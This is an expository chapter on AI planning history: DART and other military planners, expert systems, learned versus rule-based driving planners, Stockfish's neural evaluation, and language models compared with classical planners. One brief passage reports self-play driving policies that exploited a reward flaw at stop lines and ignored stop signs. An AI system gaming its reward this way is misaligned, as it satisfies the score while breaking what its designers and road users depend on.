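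Writing such advice takes an expert who understands both the domain and planning. Programs can learn simpler kinds, including macros, which combine several actions into one. A macro for the delivery robot might fetch a box from the next room in a single step. Macros make plans shorter but give the planner more options at each step, so they can cause the utility problem too. On one set of test problems, LAMA solved 39 without macros and only 13 with macros from an early learning program. A later program by Chrpa, Vallati and a colleague also learned when to exclude unpromising uses of its macros, and with its help LAMA solved 116.

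Even the order of the lines in a model can affect a planner's performance. Chrpa and Vallati describe experiments in which rearranging the predicates, actions and conditions, without changing their meaning, raised one planner's share of solved problems from about 59% to 81%. Whoever wrote the model may therefore blame the planner for being slow when the cause is the arbitrary order of lines in the file.

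### How much slow search explains

Slow search held back planners much more than expert systems. Accounts of XCON's difficulties mostly describe missing, wrong and tangled rules, which a faster matcher would not have fixed. Planning programs could solve only small problems until the late 1990s, so even a company with a perfect model of its warehouse might have had no planner able to use it. Slow inference was also a problem for Cyc.

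Faster computers alone would not have solved the problem. With 20 rooms, each added box multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by 20, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more boxes. Planners needed better estimates, and researchers found them within a few years once they stopped aiming for methods that worked well in every case. Much of the slowness of the 1970s and 1980s therefore came from the methods of the time, though no method makes every planning problem easy.

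Slow search probably had a smaller direct effect on the decline of symbolic agents than the work of maintaining their knowledge, and it mostly affected planners and Cyc. If it had been the main obstacle, planners should have spread widely after 2000. They found some important uses, but the difficulty of writing models, which Shah and colleagues described, still put many people off. Slow search added to that difficulty, since an author who needed a fast planner often had to simplify the model, reorder it or add advice.

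## Military and industrial planning systems that succeeded

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), the best-known success of military planning software, helped American military staff work out how to move troops and equipment during the Gulf War of 1990–91. People composed the plans themselves, so DART did not depend on fast search. It came from a research programme on AI planning, and people later credited it with repaying thirty years of government spending on AI.

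### Planning a deployment before DART

A large deployment depends on a database of movement requirements. Each record lists a unit or load of cargo, its starting point, the ports on its route, and the dates by which it has to leave and arrive. A record is much like the delivery robot's goal of having box 1 in room 3, with a deadline added. A medium-sized plan has about 7,000 of these records and a large one about 40,000 (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*).

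Military headquarters around the world shared these databases through a common computer system. Finding and changing records was slow and awkward. To check whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything in time, staff had to run a separate simulation, and days often passed before they could use the results to revise the plan. Berliner and colleagues write that preparing a plan's database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. They blame the military's slow purchasing of computer systems, since businesses and universities already had the workstations, relational databases and graphical displays that military planners lacked.

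DARPA had conceived DART as a testbed for new planning ideas. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Transportation Command needed something it could use immediately, and the developers built a working version in about ten weeks. They specified the program while building it. The concept of operations is dated 30 October, the functional specification 10 November, and the test report and user's manual 16 November. Staff at the Transportation Command and the European Command used DART that winter. The developers held twelve review meetings in 1991 and kept changing the program in response to users' reports. Military commands kept using it for conferences, exercises and later crises.

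### A session with DART

A planner would typically go through these steps:

1. Import the movement database, along with reference files on locations and on the standard characteristics of military units.
2. Retrieve a group of records, such as every unit due to leave from one port in a given week. Ready-made searches also find records with common errors.
3. Change the whole group with one command, for example by moving its dates or sending it through another port.
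4. Describe the available transport, including the numbers and types of aircraft and ships, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals will be open.
5. Run a simulation that applies this transport to the movement requirements.
6. Look at graphs of the simulated deliveries, adjust the plan or the transport, and run the simulation again.

Suppose a plan requires 9,000 tons of cargo to arrive by day 10. If 60 aircraft each carry 30 tons and take three days for the round trip, they deliver 600 tons a day, so the last cargo arrives on day 15. The planner could ask for 30 more aircraft, send some cargo by sea or accept a later date. But if the arrival airfield can unload only 450 tons a day, the cargo will take 20 days, and extra aircraft won't help. DART's simulators did this kind of arithmetic for thousands of loads with different routes and dates.

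Berliner and colleagues report that the time between a simulation and a revised plan fell from days to minutes. They give design targets but no measured times. In a crisis, staff were meant to be able to edit a medium-sized plan covering 30 days within six hours, and to analyse three alternative courses of action within two hours. People who can try a change in minutes will also try changes that would not have been worth waiting days for, so the developers expected planners to need more training in analysis, though less in operating the system. The developers also expected that easier access to the data would reveal how much of it needed correcting.

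### The claim that DART repaid thirty years of funding

The claim that DART repaid the investment in AI research goes back at least to *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which the US Department of Commerce published in August 1994. According to its summary, DART "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in thirty years. The summary gives no source or calculation. Tate (1996) cited the assessment in *Smart Planning* but left out "reportedly" and extended the claim to all US government investment in AI. Tate was introducing a collection of papers from the research programme that had produced DART.

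Public figures allow a rough check. From 1989 to 1994, the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research. Thirty years at that rate would come to $3.75 billion, but DARPA probably spent much less, because it was only one part of the department and its early projects were small. According to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT project that DARPA supported in the 1960s spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, and a major speech-recognition programme in the 1970s cost $3 million a year.

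The possible savings were also large. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* puts the cost of a typical round trip to the Persian Gulf at $280,000. The airlift had flown more than 25,000 such missions by August 1991, at a total cost of roughly $7 billion. To recoup each billion dollars of past research funding, DART would have had to eliminate about 3,600 missions, or one in seven.

It seems unlikely that DART saved that much on the airlift alone. Transport aircraft had been flying for about three months when its test report appeared, so it could affect only the later missions. The Military Airlift Command, which ran the flights, also had its own automated scheduling system, which may account for part of any savings. But DART covered ships as well as aircraft, and counting missions doesn't measure the value of getting forces into position sooner. The claim may be true, but nobody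 seems to have published the evidence for it.

The smaller claim that DART saved enough to cover its own programme's funding is much easier to accept. DARPA (then sometimes called ARPA) and the US Air Force jointly ran that programme, the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Planning Initiative, from 1989 to 1998. Tate puts its total funding at about $66 million. Saving 236 missions would have covered this. That is less than 1% of the airlift's missions, or about two and a half days of flying at its average rate.

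### How much of DART was AI planning

DART's design had four parts. Plan processing edited the movement records, plan analysis ran the simulations, and external integration exchanged data with other systems. Plan generation was meant to turn a deployment schedule for the major forces into the thousands of detailed records. Only this part resembles what a planner does, and in December 1992 Berliner and colleagues were still describing its "intended function". They also state that other systems were already performing all of DART's major functions in some form. The military had already been using RAPIDSIM, one of DART's two simulators, before DART.

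DART was mostly a good database editor connected to a fast simulator. Tate describes it as a product of advanced planning technologies from the research community. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996), by another participant in the programme, calls it a "transportation feasibility estimator", which better fits what it did.

According to the Commerce Department's assessment, AI research in the 1960s and 1970s led directly to windowed displays and other ordinary features of computers. Planners certainly benefited from these, so one could still credit AI research with some of their tools, but by that reasoning almost any program with windows would count as a return on AI funding.

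DART had an explicit goal and a world model, but no planner. The goal was in the movement records, which listed what had to arrive where and by when. The world model was a simulator that predicted what would happen, and staff could change the records without changing it. Staff searched for better plans themselves and used the simulator to check quickly whether each one would work, so the developers did not have to write down how an experienced officer chooses between sending a unit by sea and delaying it.

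### SOCAP, a planner that stayed a demonstration

The same programme also tried to make a machine compose the plan. SRI International, where Fikes and Nilsson had written STRIPS, applied its planner SIPE-2 to military operations and called the result SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning. SIPE-2 plans hierarchically, which means that it starts with a few broad actions and replaces each with more detailed ones. For a mission such as protecting a country's territory, SOCAP worked through five levels:

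1. Choose a general strategy, such as a show of force or a full defence.
2. Add a goal for each enemy threat, then choose the operations, forces and destinations to meet it.
3. Add the deployments that will get those forces to their destinations.
4. Add intermediate stops for airlifts where a direct flight isn't possible, and work out how long the movements take.
5. Add the remaining movements and their durations.

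The user could choose among the options at each level or let SOCAP continue automatically. When SOCAP had a plan, it passed the list of major forces to another program, which added supporting units and their transport needs. DART then tested whether the transport was feasible. Together these programs automated the step that DART's users did by hand.

In early 1992, SRI demonstrated the combination at the Pentagon and at US Central Command in Florida. Bienkowski, who led the project, concludes that the demonstrations showed "the feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of using SOCAP for large military plans. SOCAP's knowledge came from a scenario that a military college used for teaching. *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) describes SOCAP as a prototype.

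The work also exposed defects specific to SIPE-2. It could not reason properly about time, it was inflexible about resources shared between actions, and users could not choose which goal it worked on first. It also could not group several threats, for instance by location, and assign one unit to all of them. Over a few years, SRI fixed everything except the grouping, partly by adding a General Electric program that worked out consistent times for the actions.

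Some critics objected more fundamentally that human planners do not work by steadily refining broad actions into detailed ones, and that a representation like SIPE-2's could not express standards such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that this criticism overlooked SOCAP's most promising uses, which were preparing complicated input for simulators, exploring what-if questions, and doing tedious, detailed planning. The reply is reasonable, but it gives SOCAP a role closer to DART's, in which the machine does the routine work and a person decides what makes a plan good.

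### A colonel and a black box

For its last experiment, SRI connected SOCAP to a tool that Air Force officers used to write air campaign plans. More than half the work of writing such a plan is turning broad objectives into specific tasks, and SOCAP was meant to generate sets of tasks for the officers to choose from.

SRI wanted to know how its system's plans compared with those of human planners, how much knowledge a realistic plan would need, and how fast the system would run with that much knowledge. It could not test the plans' effectiveness automatically, because no tool existed to evaluate such plans and the test would have taken more knowledge engineering than the contract allowed. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck thus affected the evaluation as well as the system, since showing that the plans were good would have required another large body of expert knowledge about what makes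 a plan good.

In March 1995, SRI showed the system to two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group at the Pentagon. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, found the planner's actions hard to follow and was uncomfortable giving control to a "black box". He wanted to know what criteria it used to make choices and what trade-offs the alternatives involved. The developers had the impression that officers would accept an automatic planner if it explained its decisions in military terms and let them override the ones they disliked.

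SOCAP's rules were all explicit and could in principle be read, but reading them would not explain why the planner selected one plan over others the rules allowed. Running SOCAP in automatic mode made this worse, because it returned finished alternatives. Bienkowski lists SOCAP's ability to work as a "black box" alongside an existing tool among the project's results. This was one officer's reaction to one demonstration, but NASA's Mars rover planners similarly avoided their "plan all" command because they could not easily explain its plans to colleagues.

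### INSPECT checks plans that people wrote

Another group (Valente, Gil and Swartout) offered Checkmate's officers six possible tools before deciding what to build, as *INSPECT* describes. The officers rejected a tool for setting target priorities because they doubted that anyone could put the necessary knowledge into words. They thought checking plans against military doctrine could become a quagmire, and checking them against the rules of engagement would have needed information not readily available on computers. They chose a tool that would look for inconsistencies in plans people had written.

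INSPECT checks air campaign plans for problems such as an objective with nothing below it to carry it out, conflicting time limits, or a task with no suitable aircraft available. It gives an explanation and possible fixes for each. These plans contain hundreds or thousands of linked objectives, so such faults are easy to miss. The officers expected INSPECT to catch beginners' mistakes, but it found errors in every plan the experts had written.

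The developers needed air campaign objectives in a form that a program could interpret, but officers had been typing them as free text. Valente and colleagues found that the officers used fewer than 30 verbs, each with a limited set of possible objects, places and times, and turned this pattern into a simple grammar. Nobody had previously spelled out what counted as a reasonable objective, and the Air Force went on to use the grammar in its own effort to standardise them. Writing the grammar also made officers notice that "conduct operations", a common objective, meant nothing in an air campaign plan, since almost everything in such a plan counts as conducting operations.

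INSPECT used knowledge of what makes a plan inconsistent, which is much less than it would have needed to judge whether a plan was good. It became a central part of several DARPA demonstrations and received further funding, but Valente and colleagues do not report its use in a real campaign.

### CADET against human staffs

CADET is a planner for ground operations. An Army officer gives it a sketch and a short statement of a course of action, and it expands them into a schedule of hundreds of tasks, with routes, supplies, expected losses and likely enemy reactions. It alternates between adding detailed tasks and scheduling them, so it detects early when two tasks need the same unit. If it can't avoid overcommitting a unit, it marks the task as questionable, finishes the plan and leaves the decision to the officer.

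*A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, by Ground, Kott and Budd, compares CADET's plans for five attack scenarios with plans that human staffs had already produced for the same scenarios in Army exercises. A retired officer changed or deleted 2–3% of the entries in CADET's plans. Nine serving officers then each graded four plans from 0 to 10, without being told that a computer had produced any of them.

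| | CADET with light editing | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Scenarios with the higher grade | 2 | 2 |
| Work per plan | About 0.4 person-hours | About 16 person-hours |

The fifth scenario was a draw. With only 36 grades and a standard deviation of about 2, the trial could easily have failed to detect a real one-point difference. The reduction in labour, by a factor of about 40, was much clearer.

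Officers graded CADET's plans about as highly as those of human staffs, but this doesn't establish that either would work in battle. CADET's developers had started with a published method for estimating casualties. When it gave results that users did not expect, the developers adjusted its equations to match the opinions of a panel of officers. Because officers also graded the plans, the trial is good evidence that CADET had captured how Army officers judge plans, but much weaker evidence that its predictions were right.

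*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports that several military laboratories and a DARPA programme tried CADET, but Ground and colleagues say only that it showed promise of reaching routine use. They also found that users had trouble understanding the large tables of tasks it produced, even though the tables followed the Army's usual format. They suggest that such a table may serve mainly as shorthand for the person who made it.

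### Systems in business

Companies also used planning and other knowledge-based programs, though often inconspicuously. According to the Commerce Department's assessment, North American corporations developed about $171 million worth of knowledge-based systems for their own use in 1993, while specialist vendors earned about $150 million from such systems. Four major AI vendors lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. The assessment attributes much of the industry's trouble to the collapse of the mainframe market, but building a system in-house also has advantages. The company already has the data and the specialists, and it can judge what a better answer is worth, whereas a vendor's customer gets a general tool and still has to do the knowledge engineering.

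One system in the assessment sorted news for Reuters into almost 700 categories and saved more than $1.25 million in a year. Another, AALPS, helped the Army and Air Force load aircraft. The user placed pictures of trucks, helicopters and other cargo in a drawing of the hold, and the program used their shapes and weights to keep the aircraft balanced. AALPS cut the time needed to prepare or change a load plan from about a week to about an hour. Both systems are closer to Digital's XCON than to STRIPS because each has a fixed purpose.

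Success also made such systems less visible. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Reid Smith recalls 30 years of choosing papers for a conference on deployed AI applications. He says the papers were always about "specific solutions to specific problems", such as scheduling manufacturing at Ford. The conference gave less and less time to expert systems because they were no longer new, and people had no more reason to mention using one than to mention writing a program in Fortran. If he is right, a fall in the number of papers and products labelled "expert system" overstates the decline in their use.

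More recently, companies such as Filuta AI have used planners to test video games. Games suit planners unusually well because their rules are finite and already written as code. Testers can also reuse one model of the rules for hundreds of tests, which reduces the modeling work per test. A model that took 40 hours to write would add ten hours of work to each test in a set of four, but only six minutes in a set of 400. However, someone has to update the model if a new version of the game changes the rules.

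Factories have a different advantage, which is that engineers already keep detailed models of their equipment. Nabizada, Beers and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation*, use these to produce PDDL for aircraft assembly, in work that included an engineer from Airbus. Engineers can then ask a planner whether a proposed version of a production line could do a given job, and how its cycle time would compare with another version's. The method has four stages:

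1. Choose the part of the engineering model that matters, since a full model may describe an entire factory.
2. Mark which elements are object types, predicates and actions, and add the missing preconditions and effects.
3. Take the initial state and the goal from data about the product, such as the positions and types of its components.
4. Generate the PDDL files automatically.

A change to the equipment or the product then carries over into the planning files, which removes one of the worst maintenance problems, keeping two descriptions of the same thing consistent. Someone still has to do the second stage by hand. Nabizada and colleagues demonstrate the method in a case study, so the upkeep it would save over several years of production is unknown.

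### What the working systems had in common

The cases suggest five conditions that might explain success: a closed domain, data already in databases, a stable vocabulary, a person who approves the result, and a high value for each plan.

| System | What it covers | Source of its facts | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | Moving known units by air and sea | Existing military databases | Used in the Gulf War and afterwards |
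| SOCAP | Operations against an enemy | Teaching scenario encoded by hand | Demonstrations |
| INSPECT | Consistency of air campaign plans | Plans that officers typed into an editor | Demonstrations and further funding |
| CADET | Army battle plans | Officer's sketch and hand-written rules | Similar grades to human staffs in one trial |
| AALPS | Loading one aircraft | Shape and weight of the cargo | Used by the Army and Air Force |
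| Game tests | One video game | The game itself | One model serving hundreds of tests |
| Aircraft assembly | Part of a production line | Existing engineering models | Case study |

DART and SOCAP are the most informative pair to compare, because they came from the same programme in the same years and had similar users. Both produced very valuable plans and left the final decision to an officer, so neither factor can explain why only DART entered regular use. A better explanation is that DART's developers could import thousands of records the military already maintained, while SOCAP's developers had to encode geography, threats and tactics themselves. But DART also left people to compose the plans, and two cases can't show which difference mattered more.

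A closed domain probably helped as well. Moving a known unit through a known port involves fewer surprises than fighting an enemy who is trying to cause them. CADET could handle an opponent only by predicting the reactions its rules described.

A stable vocabulary lowers a system's cost but isn't essential. Digital kept XCON running for years while changing half its rules annually, because the program was worth more than its upkeep. The total value of the plans a model supports matters more than the value of any single plan. A handful of plans can justify a model for military deployments because each deployment is expensive, while game tests are cheap but may number in the hundreds.

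Human approval works well only if the person can tell a good plan from a bad one without too much effort. DART's users could see on a graph that a unit would arrive five days late, and they understood the plan because they had built it. Plebanek had to judge a finished plan without knowing the reasons for its contents. A person who understands the plan can also supply whatever is missing from the goal, such as how much risk is acceptable, so the developers don't have to put it into the vocabulary.

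This evidence comes only from systems that someone thought worth describing. The Commerce Department's assessment mentions that dozens of AI vendors came and went, and many of their customers presumably also had closed domains and good data. Those conditions may be necessary for success, or nearly so, but these cases can't show that they are sufficient.

### Explicit goals or narrow scope

The successes and the failures both had explicit goals, so narrow scope better explains the difference. SOCAP's goals were at least as explicit as DART's, and its methods for pursuing them were far more advanced. Narrow scope limited what developers had to write down, because they could leave most of the world out of the model and have people deal with the cases it didn't cover.

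But narrow scope alone would favour ordinary software just as much. An aircraft's load always has to balance, so the programmers of AALPS would lose little by building that requirement into the code. Keeping the goal separate is useful when it changes much more often than the model. DART's users kept changing which units had to arrive and when, while ships and ports behaved much as before. Game testers want a different outcome from each test of a game, but its rules stay the same between versions. Without an explicit goal, each request in either case would need a new program, or at least a new script.

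This also limits what we can conclude from these successes about hand-built agents in general. They confirm that an explicit goal works well with an adequate model, and that people could get such a model where the domain was small or an organisation had already recorded it for other reasons. A household robot has neither advantage, because nobody keeps a database of where people leave their shoes and its owner may ask for almost anything.

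## How learned systems displaced hand-built models

A program can learn where people leave their shoes from the many photographs and videos that show it. Such learning began to work well only in the 2010s, about twenty years after the market for expert systems collapsed, so it can't have caused the collapse. Learned systems first took over tasks that hand-built ones had never done well, such as recognising speech and images. They overtook strong hand-built programs much later, and in some tasks they still haven't clearly done so.

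### The boom and the collapse

In the early 1980s Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers for logical reasoning. American officials feared falling behind, and DARPA funded AI for weapons and military planning. Academics founded companies to sell "shells", expert systems without rules, which customers would fill with their own knowledge. Sales fell in the late 1980s, and most of the companies closed, merged or moved into other businesses.

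In 2018 several of the founders met to discuss what had gone wrong, and many of the causes they gave were commercial (Computer History Museum, *Why Did Expert Systems Decline?*, transcript, 2018). Some shells ran on Lisp machines, workstations designed for the programming language Lisp. Fritz Kunze, who sold Lisp software, recalls that these cost about $100,000 each and that the government told defence contractors to buy them (Computer History Museum, *Expert Systems Applications in Larger Corporations*, 2018). At that price, competitors could easily undercut companies whose software needed a Lisp machine.

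Government money also led the vendors to overestimate demand. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the shell vendors, said the company was taking in a million dollars a month just after its product shipped. But the buyers were early adopters testing what the technology could do, and many then decided it was too expensive or chose to build their own.

Corporate computing departments were another obstacle. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded two of the companies, tried to move a product from Shell's research group into its main computing operation. The manager there had struggled to get approval for one new piece of software and thought adding Lisp was crazy. A failure in such a department could cost the company $100 million in a day, and its managers feared for their jobs.

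The founders' technical explanations mostly concerned knowledge. Feigenbaum once asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America about expert systems, and the president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." It was also expensive to keep the knowledge current. Feigenbaum put the upkeep of XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987. Lenat added that customers of Inference's shell switched off its advanced features because they didn't understand them, then got too little from the shell to cover its cost.

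Hardware prices can't be the main explanation, because Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter on the industry, remembered the tools for personal computers and mainframes fading at about the same time. Bad management doesn't fully explain the decline either. A historian at the meeting pointed out that academics had also founded database companies in those years, and somebody in that business was bound to become a billionaire. Databases replaced something every company already had, whereas Harmon thought most companies had never needed an expert system. Several founders disagreed, but they had more reason than Harmon to believe better managers would have saved their companies.

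Some of the old vendors survived by selling "business rules" software to banks and government agencies. The software used much the same kind of inference, but its knowledge came from procedures customers had already written down, so nobody had to interview an expert. This suggests that commercial mistakes and expensive machines explain why other vendors failed so suddenly, while the cost of getting knowledge from experts kept their market small.

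Meanwhile, researchers in other fields were turning to statistics. By the 1980s, speech recognition programs that estimated probabilities from recordings were outperforming those based on hand-written phonetic rules, and machine translation followed in the 1990s. In 2012 a deep neural network, which learns its own features from examples, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language models trained on huge collections of text came next. By the mid-2020s developers were giving these models tools and letting them carry out long tasks as agents.

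### What learning changes and what it costs

When a specialist told McDermott that XCON had made a mistake, he asked for the reason and wrote a rule. Someone training a model can add the corrected case to the examples and train again, without anyone stating the reason. The model can also pick up conditions that nobody listed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model trained only to imitate recorded traffic. The model stayed well aligned with its lane, probably because the human drivers in the recordings did.

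Retraining is less precise than editing rules, though. A programmer can read a new rule and see which cases it covers, but retraining may change the answer to any case, and only testing shows which answers changed.

Learning also needs a lot of data. Driving policies can learn by self-play, in which one policy controls all the cars in a simulator and improves by trial and error. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* shows how much variety this takes:

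| Maps used in training | Test runs with a collision that was the policy's fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Recordings of human driving can replace some of the maps. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recordings cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). The other large requirement is computing power. GigaFlow, a self-play system, trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

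The goal also becomes harder to find. A policy that imitates drivers contains no statement of its goal. A policy trained by trial and error has a reward, a formula that scores its behaviour, but the formula is in the training program, and changing it usually means training again. Some policies take the weights of the reward as an input, so a user can ask for more cautious or more aggressive driving without retraining. Distelzweig and colleagues used ten such weights, which give the user a small set of goals to adjust, limited to those the designers included.

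A reward, like a planner's goal, can omit something its designers want. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies, meant for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia, that exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to give way. The researchers had to watch the policies drive to find these problems, whereas somebody reading a planner's file might have spotted a missing goal.

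### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made the best-known case for accepting these costs in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. The lesson is bitter because the losing researchers had put their own understanding into their programs.

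Rodney Brooks, whose robots had no central model, replied that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People used their knowledge of images to design networks that could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. They also choose the training data and the network's structure. Brooks also objected to the growing amount of computing and energy that learned systems use.

His objection is right about how people build learned systems, but Sutton could accept most of it. Designing a network that suits images takes far less knowledge than describing every object in them. The word "eventually" is a harder problem for Sutton, because whenever a hand-built system wins, he can reply that the learned one needs more computing power, much as Lenat could always reply that Cyc needed more axioms. Sutton's lesson favours search as well as learning, so it doesn't imply that planners will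 disappear.

### Stockfish swaps its evaluation and keeps its search

The chess engine Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, skipping lines that can't affect its choice. It can rarely search to the end of the game, so it has to estimate how good the position is where it stops. Until 2020 it did this with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and tuned through huge numbers of test games. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains how Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions.

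Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and the difference between two ratings predicts the share of points the stronger side will score. The network at first added more than 80 Elo points, enough to score about 61% against the old version. The first full release with the network gained 130 points, which corresponds to 68%, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The old formula was about 250 points weaker than the network by August 2023, when the developers deleted it, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. At that difference, the network would score about 81%.

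Stockfish's developers had hoped that the hand-written code would supply useful inputs to the network, but it never did. By the end, it made up about a quarter of the program and added roughly 2 Elo points, because it was faster than the network in nearly decided positions. *Remove classical evaluation* calls the hand-written code probably the best of its kind, so this was a fair test of expert knowledge against learning.

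But the test covered only one part of the engine. People still write the rules of chess and the goal of checkmate into the code, and the search still works through explicit moves. The network replaced the estimate of how promising a position is, which is roughly what relaxed plans provide in FF. FF calculates its estimate from whatever goal it is given, whereas the network's estimate is tied to winning at ordinary chess. If the goal became losing all one's pieces, the search could stay the same but the network would need retraining. Chess is also unusually well suited to learning, because its rules are exact and computers can generate as many positions as training requires. The Stockfish project reports training recent networks on over 100 billion positions.

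### Rule-based planners on the road

Driving has no exact rules for what other people will do, so it should favour learning more than chess does. But in 2023 a planner based on rules beat the learned ones on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, started from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car in front:

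```
acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]
```

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it should keep. The car accelerates at up to a, but less as it nears its target speed, and it brakes if the gap becomes too small. People choose a, v₀, s* and the exponent δ. The new planner, PDM-Closed, uses this formula as follows:

1. Find the lanes along the route and take their centre line.
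2. Assume that all other road users keep their present speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three positions (on the centre line or a metre to either side).
4. Simulate each candidate for four seconds and score it for safety, progress and comfort.
5. Follow the best one, or brake hard if even that would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The test used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. When the other cars reacted to it, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100, compared with 77 for the old formula alone and 72 for the best learned planner. The learned planners were better at predicting what a human driver had done, but small errors built up once they were in control and could take the car off the road. The version that won the 2023 competition added a learned part that adjusted only the path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller didn't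 use the path that far ahead, so the learned part improved the prediction score without affecting the driving.

PDM-Closed had several advantages. It received exact positions for every object and a detailed map, and its scoring closely resembled the benchmark's own. The other cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with cars controlled by a learned model, and the learned planners did clearly better. PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

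Learned planners have since improved, as these scores from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) show. The last column gives scores on interPlan, a set of unusual situations that researchers added to nuPlan.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Unusual scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
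| GigaFlow | Learned by self-play | 93.8 | not reported |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GigaFlow's result supports Sutton's argument because it outperformed the rules through an enormous amount of practice. Mosaic did slightly better than GigaFlow by running PDM-Closed alongside a version of FlowDrive that already included some rules. It rejects any proposal it predicts will cause a collision, then picks the best of the rest. Mosaic caused 16 collisions in the ordinary scenarios, compared with 25 for each of the two planners alone.

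Evidence is mixed for the common claim that rules fail in unusual situations. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat both purely learned planners with reported interPlan scores. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that a learned planner did better on a different set of hard scenarios, at least when the other cars replayed their recorded movements. But researchers had picked those scenarios because PDM-Closed did poorly on them. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that such tests partly measure the limits of that one design, and reports much better results from a rule-based planner that can change its route.

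Distelzweig and colleagues chose 1,000 scenarios with a lot of interaction, such as merges and blocked lanes, and another 1,000 at random. With other cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, their self-play policy scored 47 in the interactive scenarios, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 24. In the random scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 64 and the self-play policy scored 59. A hybrid that used the rules first, and the learned policy when the rules produced no acceptable path, beat both in each set.

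All these planners received perfect information about their surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed that advantage. It used UniAD, a learned model that drives from camera images, and kept the part that detects objects and road. Each of sixteen textbook planners then took the place of the part that decides where to go. In a photorealistic simulator, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen beat it, and the best scored 41.8, although a newer learned model reached 44.9. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner, which received the same detections. So in many of these crashes, UniAD's detections included the information needed to avoid the car.

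### Language models against LAMA

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the performance of models such as GPT-3 was "dismal" on simple tasks that people could easily do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files describing the task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had to write out the whole plan without tools. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, the planners LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition had 30 minutes per task.

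Every name in the files was also replaced with a random string. This doesn't affect a planner, but it shows how much a language model relies on the meaning of words like "truck".

| System | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
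| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 41 more tasks than LAMA, and newer models would probably do better. It solved all 45 tasks in a domain with a repetitive pattern, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. When the names were replaced with random ones, it still recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names.

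The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. Unlike a language model, a planner can also guarantee the shortest plan. For a company that already has a good PDDL model, a planner is usually the cheaper choice.

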